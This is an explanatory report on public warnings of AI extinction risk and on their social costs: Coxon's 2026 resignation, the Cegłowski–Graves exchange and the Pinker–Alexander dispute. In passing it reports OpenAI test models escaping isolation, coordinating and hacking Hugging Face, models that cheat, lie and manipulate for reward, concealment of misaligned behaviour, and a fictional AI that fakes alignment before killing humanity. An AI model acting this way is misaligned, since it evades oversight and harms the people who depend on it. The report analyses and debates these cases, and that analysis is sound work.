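# The social costs of AI alarmism, and whether it distorts how AI risks are taken seriously

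## What AI alarmism means and who raises the alarm

In this report, AI alarmism means public warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens catastrophe or human extinction. Critics use the word to imply exaggeration, but here it covers all such warnings, whether or not they are sound. The people who give them include prominent scientists, full-time campaigners, and the heads and employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

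Much of the criticism concerns how the warnings affect society, whether or not they are accurate. Critics say that talk of extinction encourages insular thinking among believers, draws attention away from the damage AI already does, erodes public trust, causes distress and sometimes violence, advertises the technology and distorts politics. People who think the warnings are justified reply that some of these harms are slight or unproven, and that others are worth accepting to tell the public about a real danger. How dangerous AI is therefore matters more to some of these criticisms than to others.

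### The vocabulary and the quarrel over it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs from machines would count. People often use the term more narrowly. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. Others use it for any outcome they would call disastrous, which affects the numbers that people quote. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Newspapers print the two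 figures side by side, although they are estimates of different events.

Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost jobs. An essayist in Prospect adds AI-generated filler that pollutes public information, the theft of intellectual property, the energy used by data centres and the hidden toll on the people who prepare data. The essayist notes that none of these harms requires a machine powerful enough to displace humanity. But the line between present harm and existential risk is less clear than the debate suggests. In July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in was a present harm, and people who fear human extinction also cite it as an early sign of that danger.

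The AI-risk community consists of the researchers, funders, forums and campaigners who work on catastrophic risk from AI. Many have roots in the rationalist movement, which grew up around online forums about how to reason well, or in effective altruism, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Some people who warn about AI are outside this community. Hinton came to the subject from a career in mainstream computer science, and Gowers says that until recently climate change worried him more than AI did.

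Calling someone an alarmist implies that the alarm is unjustified, which is usually the point in dispute. "Doomer" is a mostly dismissive word for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely, but speakers apply it to people who disagree with each other. It covers the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, who expect that building superintelligence with today's methods would lead to extinction, as well as people who put the risk at one in ten. "Doom" is just as loose. Axios describes it as a catch-all that includes both criminals who use AI to design a biological weapon and systems that escape human control.

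Some writers who reject the extinction warnings are still pessimistic about AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, writes of "AI doomsaying" and says he worries more about people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. The Prospect essayist doubts that doomers differ much from boosters, the technology's enthusiasts, since both proclaim its awesome power. Other critics describe a moral panic, meaning public fear out of proportion to the harm, or make an "outside argument", which judges alarmists' beliefs by their effects on the people who hold them.

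### From a philosophy book to a mass audience

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers go back at least to *Frankenstein* in 1818. The best-known early version of the modern warning is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that they might be unable to stop it. For most of the following decade this remained a specialist worry. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as circulating among AI researchers, effective altruist forums and a few public figures. Politicians mostly left it alone.

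ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and brought AI to wide public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but none of the leading laboratories stopped.

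In May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its case, that the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom they describe as the three most cited living scientists in the field. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it, whereas the signatories of the pause letter had asked for a specific action within a set time.

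Hinton left Google in the same month to speak freely about the dangers. Other departures followed. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. Lichtenberg reports that his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about one million views in two days. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the argument to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

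In summer 2026, people warning about AI could cite concrete events. Within weeks of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the United States government to back tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for "extreme caution".

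### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two days later, on September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it on the social network X. Coxon was 27 and had trained as a mathematician at Cambridge. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

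Coxon's most widely shared line was his claim that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but admit to fear in private. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* gives the thread at length, including his account of why they carry on. He thought many at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes well but had concluded that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon wanted the laboratories to coordinate and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what the models can do.

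Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* stressed that the estimate was personal, and Anthropic has not adopted it as an official figure. Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher who also wrote in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

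These replies are good evidence for Coxon's main claim, that people inside the companies hold this belief, but much weaker evidence that the belief is right. The thread contains little argument about how extinction would happen, and Hubinger gave a figure without showing how it was derived. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) judged the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but considered it reckless to dismiss people who see models that the public does not. Coxon's colleagues also don't represent the whole field. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in April that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the human species.

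Coxon and Hubinger disagree with those experts less than it seems, because both were talking about future AI rather than the AI of September 2026. After giving the 10 percent figure, Hubinger clarified that "the risk from present models is low", and said the worry was superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Some outlets reported this as a claim that current models pose no extinction threat at all. Coxon did make that claim. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026) quotes him telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", and explaining that present models might hack into something and badly damage infrastructure but could not outsmart humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 similarly found today's systems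 incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Coxon differs from the sceptics in his forecast. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the day after the resignation, over a hundred times the early audience for Sharma's warning seven months earlier. US senators from both parties took up the subject within about two days. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, just as Sharma left. By September, opposition to a local data centre was 71 percent or higher in both the Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls, so a post accusing AI companies of recklessness reached an audience already annoyed with them. It was less clear what that audience should do, and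 Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's main call to action was meant for other AI researchers.

Coxon's finances drew attention because they bore on his sincerity. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest, and so no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Some reports said that he gave up his Anthropic stock, which is true in the sense that he left before earning it. He kept his OpenAI stock and has not disclosed how much he holds. At a Stanford event in November, the political scientist Rob Reich pressed him about it, and NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he said he liked the money and agreed that it was "blood money". It is hard to infer his motives from these shares, because he profits if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies but probably loses if it leads to the ban he suggested.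 At the same event, Coxon said he was unsure that leaving had been the right decision, since he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research.

### Who warns, and whom they address

Press coverage in September tended to lump all the warnings together. They come from people in quite different positions, so a criticism that applies to one group may not apply to another.

Independent campaigners, such as the staff of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, address the public and legislators. They sell no AI product, but they depend on donors and attention, and someone who has argued a single thesis for twenty years has a reputation that depends on it. They tend to make the strongest claims. Bensinger and colleagues write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, and they want a rapid and aggressive policy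 response. The Inquirer reported that by spring 2026 campaign groups were signing up video makers to spread the message.

Academics speak first to their peers and the press, and most have less at stake in the answer. Their estimates are lower than MIRI's and less certain than they appear in print. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI advances cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. When the question was specifically about catastrophe through loss of control over AI, the typical answer was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. That it is higher suggests that researchers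 are not firmly committed to these numbers. Hinton's estimates have also varied, and Bensinger and colleagues quote him at 10 percent over 20 years on one occasion and at more than 50 percent on another. Academics can also lend their names because they are uncertain. Gowers joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute founded by another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, and explained that he did so because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

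Company staff have seen unreleased models, which gives their testimony weight, but most of them own stock, which gives critics a reason to discount it. They often write for colleagues. Coxon's closing appeal was to researchers at the laboratories, but the July letter bypassed the signatories' employers and went to the American government. Those who warn about AI but remain at the companies have to explain why they stay. Marks says that commercial incentives and the fear of less responsible rivals keep the companies building, and that he works on safety research hoping to make the worst outcomes less likely.

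Company heads have the widest audience and the most mixed motives, because regulators, customers, recruits and investors all hear what they say. Days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI. Critics quoted by Axios say that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours incumbents. Whatever its merits, that charge is strongest against executives and very weak against a nonprofit that wants the industry stopped. It also fits some executive warnings better than others. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026) describes a passage in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warns investors that the models it uses for coding, research and safety evaluations could conceal misaligned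 behaviour and undermine oversight. Companies must disclose material risks in such a filing, and investors can sue over omissions, so a warning there is a poor example of hype.

### Cost and distortion

Complaints about AI alarmism usually mix two claims, that the warnings hurt people and that they are out of proportion to the risk. Either can be true without the other, so they need to be tested separately.

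A cost is a harm that the warnings cause even if they are true. A distortion is a gap between the attention or action a risk gets and what the evidence warrants. A society may overreact to a remote danger or neglect a near one.

Gowers gives an example of a social cost without distortion. For some time he resisted thinking about extinction risk because he feared the duties that might follow. He imagines coming to believe there was a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years, and asks whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he was not making a big effort to reduce it. If the evidence supported 30 percent, his dread and the mathematics he no longer had time for would be costs of the warning, but there would be no distortion, because someone facing such odds has good reason to be frightened and busy. If he believed 30 percent when the evidence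 supported one in a million, he would suffer just as much, and his alarm would also be a distortion. His earlier reluctance to think about the risk could have been a distortion of the opposite kind, because he would have been giving it too little attention if the danger was real.

How much attention the evidence warrants depends on more than the probability of extinction. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower that probability by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Someone who accepts this reasoning may think extinction unlikely and still believe that the world neglects the risk. A sceptic can accept the arithmetic but reject the premise, because nobody knows whether a given piece of research or regulation changes the probability at all. Anyone who concludes that alarmism distorts attention to AI risks has to take a position on such questions.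 A researcher can measure a harm, such as anxiety among people who read the warnings, without answering them, but has to answer them to judge whether the warnings were worth that harm.

The size of an audience is not evidence of distortion either. Lichtenberg draws on work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on the "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. This happens as readily with true claims as with false ones, so Coxon's hundred million views make his warning neither more nor less credible than Sharma's. The public may have paid too little attention in February 2026 or too much in September. Both responses may also have been about right, since the Hugging Face attack and the other companies' admissions gave people new evidence in between.

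## Judging the belief by what it does to believers

Some critics of AI alarmism focus less on the arguments than on the people who accept them. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, did so at length in a talk at a Zagreb conference in October 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The text of the talk is Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He was criticizing Bostrom's book, which he thought clever people were unusually likely to fall for.

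Cegłowski began with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety and could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has such laws for minds. Cegłowski then set out Bostrom's argument as six premises: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds much smarter than ours are possible, computers can still get far smaller and faster, a machine mind would work at a computer's speed, and it would want to improve itself. Anyone who accepts all six has to expect that a machine could go from human ability to something far greater in a very short time.

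Cegłowski proposed two ways to judge such a claim. The inside view means examining its arguments and evidence, and the outside view means considering the record and traits of similar claims and of the people who make them. Suppose visitors in funny robes tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years, and after an hour's conversation you are completely persuaded. You may have no answer to their arguments, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and experience suggests that they are a cult. Cegłowski also cited an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had noticed as a young man that he believed every crank history he read until he read the rebuttal. Alexander concluded that he was too easy to persuade. He is himself now one of the better-known people who warn about AI.

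### The charges

Cegłowski raised eleven objections to Bostrom's reasoning and then turned to what he called the outside argument. "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" he asked.

Cegłowski's first answer was grandiosity. Bostrom counts all the people who might live if humanity spread through the galaxy, including simulated people, and gets a total of trillions or more. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives is worth a million lives in expectation, and by that arithmetic it is irrational to work on malaria, war or poverty. Cegłowski said that people under communism had heard the same excuse, that ordinary comforts must wait until the great project was complete.

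This charge fits the warnings of 2016 better than those of 2026. Hubinger puts the risk above 10 percent, and Gowers counted only people alive today to reach his figure of eight million lives, so neither relies on a tiny probability or on simulated people. Warnings can still be grandiose without that arithmetic. The essayist in Prospect accuses the technology companies of cultivating a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations are dangerous because they are products of special genius.

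Cegłowski also complained of megalomania. He said that people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world treat this as a reason for intelligent people to take it over first. The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *The cult of AI armageddon*, makes a similar complaint about effective altruists. She writes that they think their high IQs and moral reasoning make them uniquely able to prevent disaster, that their broadly utilitarian ethics permits the odd lie for the greater good, and that they therefore see no harm in gaining money and power. She lists Anthropic's backers from the movement, including the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, but their funding doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic lied. Coxon's report that his former colleagues thought they had to build superintelligence first is better evidence for the charge. That is close to the reasoning Cegłowski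 described, though the report comes from a single witness.

Two more charges concern how believers think. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about and no experiment could test it with the technology of the time. He also thought enthusiasts gave each other credit for outlandish ideas, because holding one showed the courage to follow an argument to its conclusion. His example was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor then working at Google who believes he will never die.

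Cegłowski considered "AI cosplay" his most serious charge. Bostrom lists six things a machine would have to master to take over the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Cegłowski thought AI believers in Silicon Valley were working through the same list. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Cegłowski, Altman had set teams to reinvent cities and was working behind the scenes to influence an election. Cegłowski had also seen rationalists call people they considered ineffective "non-player characters", the scripted figures in a video game. He compared such believers to children in a tent who are frightened by their own shadows, because they imagine how a godlike intelligence would behave, begin to behave that way, and are alarmed by the result.

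### The likeness to religion

Cegłowski thought the belief was a religion that atheists could accept, because they could imagine building a God and did not have to start by believing in one. In his account, the machine would know everything, be able to do anything, and be either benevolent or the Devil. Believers had to act now, and they needed money. He counted four routes to immortality in the literature: medicine that keeps the body young, brain scans, reconstruction of the dead from other people's memories, and, if the world is a simulation, restoration from a backup.

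Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both describe a world divided between good and bad, a sense of alienation from it, and the hope of a new world with new bodies to live in. Kurzweil and Moravec were looking forward to the machines, so Geraci's findings apply more directly to enthusiasts than to people who fear extinction. The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork, online and in person, among groups interested in superintelligence and among transhumanists, who want technology to overcome human limits. In a 2019 article she described both hope and despair in these circles about the future they expected. Such work helps explain why a belief attracts people and how it feels to hold it, but it is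 much weaker evidence about what machines will do.

In late 2026 the comparison entered an industry argument about "handoverism", the idea of letting AI systems take charge. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who described it as handing control to "an AI God" and saw a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among people building AI. An Axios reporter wrote that executives were objecting to a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Thezvi notes that this claim often comes from OpenAI, a competitor, and Jan Leike has denied that any silent consensus for a handover exists. Opposition also comes from people alarmed about AI, including thezvi, who sees no good alternative to handing over power except not building superintelligence at all. Some people may well regard AI with something like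 religious submission, but they are not necessarily the people who warn against it.

### Evidence, harm and bad reasoning

These charges could support three different conclusions, and Cegłowski moved between them without saying so. The traits might be evidence that the belief is false, as he implied when he said that the culture of AI alarmism "should make us hesitate to take it seriously". They might be harmful in themselves, whatever AI turns out to do, which was his concern when he discussed cosplay. Or they might lead a community to reason badly, as it would if its members earned credit for outlandishness.

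Each conclusion needs a different test. To find out whether the traits are evidence about a warning's truth, one would compare movements whose warnings came true with movements whose warnings failed. Measuring harm would require comparing believers with similar people who do not share the belief. To judge a community's reasoning, one would examine its forecasts and how it writes, publishes and treats critics.

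Matthew Graves replied to the talk on behalf of MIRI in 2017. His *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* goes through all the objections. Graves accepted that most people who expected the world to be transformed soon have been wrong, and that a listener should be more skeptical of an idea that looks crankish. But his general answer was that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once a listener has examined someone's reasons, it hardly matters whether that person looks like a crank. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly thought they could fly would have lost money, and would have done better to study the engineering.

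Graves also objected that outside arguments work equally well against true and false unusual beliefs. Insulting a clown is just as effective whether he says that two and two make four or five. If Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat helped to prevent famine, had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have rejected the prediction because almost nobody in history could truthfully say the same. Graves thought it acceptable to miss every such "first" where experiments are cheap, since the experiment will correct the mistake, but he called it a fatal flaw where experiments are expensive.

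Graves quickly answered some lesser charges. Cegłowski had said that believers must also accept nanotechnology, galactic expansion and probably the idea that we live in a simulation. Graves replied that these are separate beliefs and that he found the simulation idea deeply questionable himself. He also could not see why worrying about AI would make anyone want to collect more personal data. These are good answers, because Cegłowski was partly describing the tastes of one Californian subculture, and a person can fear AI without sharing them.

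### How much should the traits count?

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a movement's cult-like traits should lower a reader's confidence in its warning. Suppose the reader initially gives the warning a 10 percent chance of being true, and that cult-like traits appear in 80 percent of movements whose central claim is false and 60 percent of those whose claim is true. Out of 1,000 such warnings, 100 would be true and 900 false. The traits would appear in 60 of the true cases and 720 of the false ones. Of those 780 movements, 60 are right, so the reader should lower the estimate only from 10 percent to about 7.7 percent.

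The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on how odd the traits seem. If only 5 percent of true movements looked like cults, the reader would find 5 true cases among 725 and should lower their estimate to about 0.7 percent. So the outside argument is strong when it relies on traits that true warnings seldom produce. Urgency, requests for money and talk of enormous stakes are weak evidence, because people who had found a real danger to everyone would also be in a hurry, need money and say the stakes were enormous. Rewards for outlandish ideas are stronger evidence, because a real danger gives nobody a reason to offer them. Quietly moving the date of doom each time it passes would be stronger evidence still.

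This kind of reasoning is easy to overdo. A critic who applied the 80-to-60 ratio once for each of six charges would lower a 10 percent estimate to below 2 percent. But the charges are not independent, because someone who thinks the fate of the world is at stake will tend to feel important, urgent and heroic all at once. A reader who reached 10 percent by remembering how often prophets of doom have been wrong has already taken the outside view into account.

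Graves's principle has a weakness too, because it works only for a listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones. Cegłowski had said he could not, at least on this subject. He called himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and said that believers in superintelligence "can argue you into the ground". Suppose, again for illustration, that brilliant advocates persuade him of 90 percent of true warnings and 70 percent of false ones. If he first gives a warning a 10 percent chance of being true, being persuaded should raise that only to 12.5 percent, so he would be sensible to look at the robes as well. A machine learning researcher can rely more on the arguments, but most voters and legislators are more like Cegłowski.

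Nobody knows the real rates, and they would depend on the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. The traits would look damning in a comparison with UFO cults, but less so in one with physicists who gave early warning of nuclear weapons. Graves added that even in 2017 the worry about AI did rather well on appearances alone, and as evidence he named researchers he thought respectable, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Geoffrey Hinton.

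### If the warning is true, the harm remains

Even if Graves were completely right on this point, that would not answer Cegłowski's complaint about harm. If superintelligence threatened everyone, it would still be wrong for powerful people to treat others as scripted characters. It would arguably be worse, since some of those powerful people would be building the dangerous machines.

Graves wrote that nobody should set the nuclear security budget by how impressed they were with the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Graves is right about the budget, but Szilárd's temperament would have mattered a good deal if someone had proposed to put him in sole charge of the bombs, and much of Cegłowski's talk was about who should have power. He said that people who confidently reach preposterous conclusions from long abstract reasoning "are the wrong people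 to be running a culture."

Graves said that he and Cegłowski agreed on the hazards of manipulating people and seizing power. They disagreed about whether people interested in AI alignment behave worse than other programmers, engineers or mathematicians, and neither had much evidence. Cegłowski's cases came from an industry full of ambitious people, and he had no comparison group. He also could not tell whether the belief makes people grandiose or grandiose people take up the belief. Graves said only that a difference was not clear to him.

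Altman, Cegłowski's leading example, has become an awkward one. He went on to run OpenAI, so Cegłowski was right to think his ambitions were worth watching. But Stock reports that Altman has since called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement", and that members of the movement on OpenAI's board, part of the community Cegłowski feared, temporarily removed him in 2023.

Believers may also do less for other people if they think everyone is doomed. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker raised this possibility in an earlier essay against apocalyptic thinking. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that we should focus on looking after ourselves and those we love. The question was about the world's future in general rather than about AI, and the survey could not show whether pessimism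 caused this attitude.

### Reasoning that experiment cannot check

The complaint about bad reasoning connects the other two, because a community that reasons badly gives outsiders good reason to distrust arguments they cannot check. Pinker made this complaint in a comment in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), saying that people who fear AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He said they start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another.

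Pinker is right that small doubts add up. If each of Bostrom's six premises had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be 53 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 26 percent, and at 50 percent each, under 2 percent. But a 26 percent chance of a runaway superintelligence would not be reassuring, and Cegłowski himself thought some of the premises were easy to accept. The calculation also assumes that catastrophe requires all six premises to be true. If it could happen in other ways, the total risk is higher than this calculation suggests.

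Graves admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". MIRI tried to remedy this by making its ideas precise enough for others to refute, for example by asking how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. A full test of a prediction of extinction would kill everybody. Graves compared the situation to aircraft design, where a full test may kill the pilot, so engineers have to rely on theory more than someone building a sandcastle does.

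In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument they can respond to and no single text that unifies it. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, in response to critics who, they said, were telling them their work would destroy the world. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Barnett and his coauthors would accept only empirical evidence, a demand Yudkowsky had anticipated years before.

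By late 2026 some of the relevant evidence was empirical. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) argued that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He said that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the models did not see humans as obstacles and were not trying to take full control.

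Researchers can now test whether a model deceives its overseers and whether a proposed remedy works, which they could not do in 2016. The string theory comparison is therefore out of date for much of the argument. It still applies to some extent to the last part, because sceptics doubt that the two things missing from the July attack will ever appear.

### What has happened to the 2016 predictions

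Cegłowski's objections to Bostrom's reasoning included several claims about how AI would develop, and some are now out of date. He argued that an AI would at first be "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world", and would have to talk people into doing things. He compared it to Stephen Hawking, who was brilliant but could not make a cat get into a carrier. Graves replied that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, hire freelancers or rent computers. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents did not have to talk anyone into anything. According to Jesse Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, coordinated, and hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure as well. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it.

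Cegłowski also doubted that AI could improve itself. He said that a neurosurgeon cannot become the best in the world by operating on the part of the brain that is good at neurosurgery, and that the neural networks of 2016 could be adjusted only by retraining them on more data. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports a November estimate by METR, an independent research firm, that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year earlier. More computing power could not explain the change, but AI had become better at helping the company to improve its models. Here the company wants the improvement and the AI helps to produce it, which is different from a machine rapidly rewriting its own mind. Bostrom's sixth premise, that the machine itself would want to improve, may therefore not be necessary.

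Cegłowski was further off in guessing that people would have to look after an infant AI for decades before it could do much harm. Ten years after his talk, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

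Other parts of the talk have aged well. Cegłowski said that progress was coming from huge amounts of data and relatively simple neural networks, and that their inner workings were hard to understand. He said people who could not build a secure webcam had no hope of safely designing a superintelligence. He offered this as a reason to doubt the alarmists, but it seems a better reason to share their concern. Graves more or less agreed with the claim, and said a sensible safety plan should not depend on getting everything right the first time. The larger question behind Hawking's cat, whether much greater intelligence would be enough to control humanity, remains open.

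### Pinker and Alexander

The quarrel over ideas and persons resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander complained on X that Pinker had said, or promoted others who said, that people feared AI only because they were male and that nobody could trust them because they led "unconventional lifestyles". These are crude outside arguments. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, turned down the debate as "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most doom scenarios were preposterous, but said that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person. The distinction is fair, though his 2023 comment about bad epistemic habits criticized people.

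Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. The report also notes the irony that many of the people driving the AI race came from the group that had been warning about it. The risks Pinker takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents, and he thinks careful safety engineering will do more to address them than talk of doom.

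In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to superintelligence, since any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly. Cegłowski had expressed much the same doubt in 2016. Alexander cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on a benchmark, whether it tests grammar, trivia or software engineering. He also recalls a joke paper that used the same kind of reasoning as Pinker to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person. This is a strong reply to the claim that "smarter" means nothing. It does less to show how much power a smarter machine would have, because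 Pinker also argued that any system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In a 2022 debate, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would not become generally smarter. GPT-4 could do the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that the models would improve exponentially. This is also an outside argument, since it judges a claim by the past performance of the person making it. But someone's record of predictions about AI is a much better guide to their next one than their sex or lifestyle.

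On November 23 Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which an AI pretends to be aligned, brings great prosperity and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was then about six weeks away. The point about timing is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, and 2027 was the date for the leap in AI abilities that sets the story in motion. A forecast with dates can at least be publicly proved wrong, and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its timeline openly, unlike a sect that quietly moves the date of the apocalypse. When it brought the timeline forward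 by five months in November, it named METR's findings as its biggest new piece of evidence, as The Business Times reports.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical response published four days after Pinker's essay, awards Pinker two and a half points and Alexander one. It quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". The inconsistent answers that machine learning researchers gave AI Impacts lend Pinker some support, but such uncertain odds could be too low as easily as too high. Robbins also makes the serious point that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that they differ mainly over what kind of thing it is. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. The July attack bears on this only slightly, because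 agents that can take over computers have not shown that they could keep them running without us.

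## How the AI-risk community writes, publishes and recruits

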